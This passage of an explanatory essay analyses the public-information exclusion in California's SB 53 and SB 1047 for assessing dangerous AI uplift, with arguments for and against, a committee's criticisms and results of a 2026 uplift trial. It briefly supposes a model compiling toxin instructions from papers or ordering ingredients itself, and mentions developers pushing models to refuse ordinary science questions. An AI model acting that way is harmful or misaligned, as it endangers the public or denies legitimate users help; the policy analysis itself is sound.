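The result under SB 53 depends on whether "the information" means the recipe, which is public, or the tailored explanation, which no textbook contains. The net new criterion raises the same difficulty, since a harm that looks old in a general description looks new in a detailed one.

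Small changes to the case would change the answer. If the model only recited the recipe, the exclusion in SB 53 would clearly apply, and OpenAI would place the model in its lowest tier. If the model combined ten papers into one set of instructions, each fact would be public, but no single source would present them in a similar form, so SB 53 would probably cover the risk. If the model ordered the ingredients itself, the exclusion would not apply to that step, because ordering is an action rather than information.

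### For and against the exclusion

The main argument for excluding public information is that restricting it would prevent little harm while obstructing a lot of legitimate work. Someone who wants to misuse the information can find it in a published journal, while a chemistry student or a doctor treating a poisoning may need the same facts. A developer that might be held responsible whenever its models repeated a dangerous fact available in a library would have good reason to make them refuse ordinary scientific questions.

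In *Guide to SB 1047*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter suggested broadening the exemption to cover anything that a human expert could provide, since people can already write computer viruses. This would go too far, because it would exclude most of the risk that uplift trials try to measure. An expert could help a novice make almost any known weapon, but most experts would refuse, and few novices know an expert. The commenter acknowledged that limiting the exemption to cyber risks might be safer.

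The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection criticised its own exclusion on two grounds. One was that advanced AI would in effect receive the protections of Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The comparison is imperfect, but the concern is fair, because a model generates its own text rather than hosting what other people write.

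The committee's other concern was that information found online might have come from another advanced AI. SB 53 only partly addresses this. A developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot, but it might cite a web page that the chatbot wrote, and it may not be able to tell who wrote it. The exclusion can also expand without any AI involvement. If somebody posts detailed instructions for a toxin, the danger grows, but every developer's duty to assess that information immediately shrinks.

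The strongest objection is that secrecy may not be the main barrier. A novice can have access to all the necessary facts and still not know which ones matter, what order they go in or why an attempt failed. In the 2026 trial of written biology questions, the group with AI was more than three times as accurate as the group without it, even though both groups could search the internet.

The same trial offers some support for the exclusion, because AI gave no advantage in the one exercise where everyone had the key paper. Most public information is harder to find and use than a paper people already have, so a developer should compare how much the model and public sources each help a user, rather than check whether both contain the same facts. The phrase "substantially similar form" allows this reading.

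The exclusion was also easier to justify in SB 1047 than it is in SB 53, because counting public information as dangerous could have blocked a model's release under the vetoed bill. Under SB 53, including a doubtful case means some extra testing and a few more paragraphs in a report. A developer that is unsure whether its model merely repeats a textbook or teaches better than one can therefore assess the risk without much added work.
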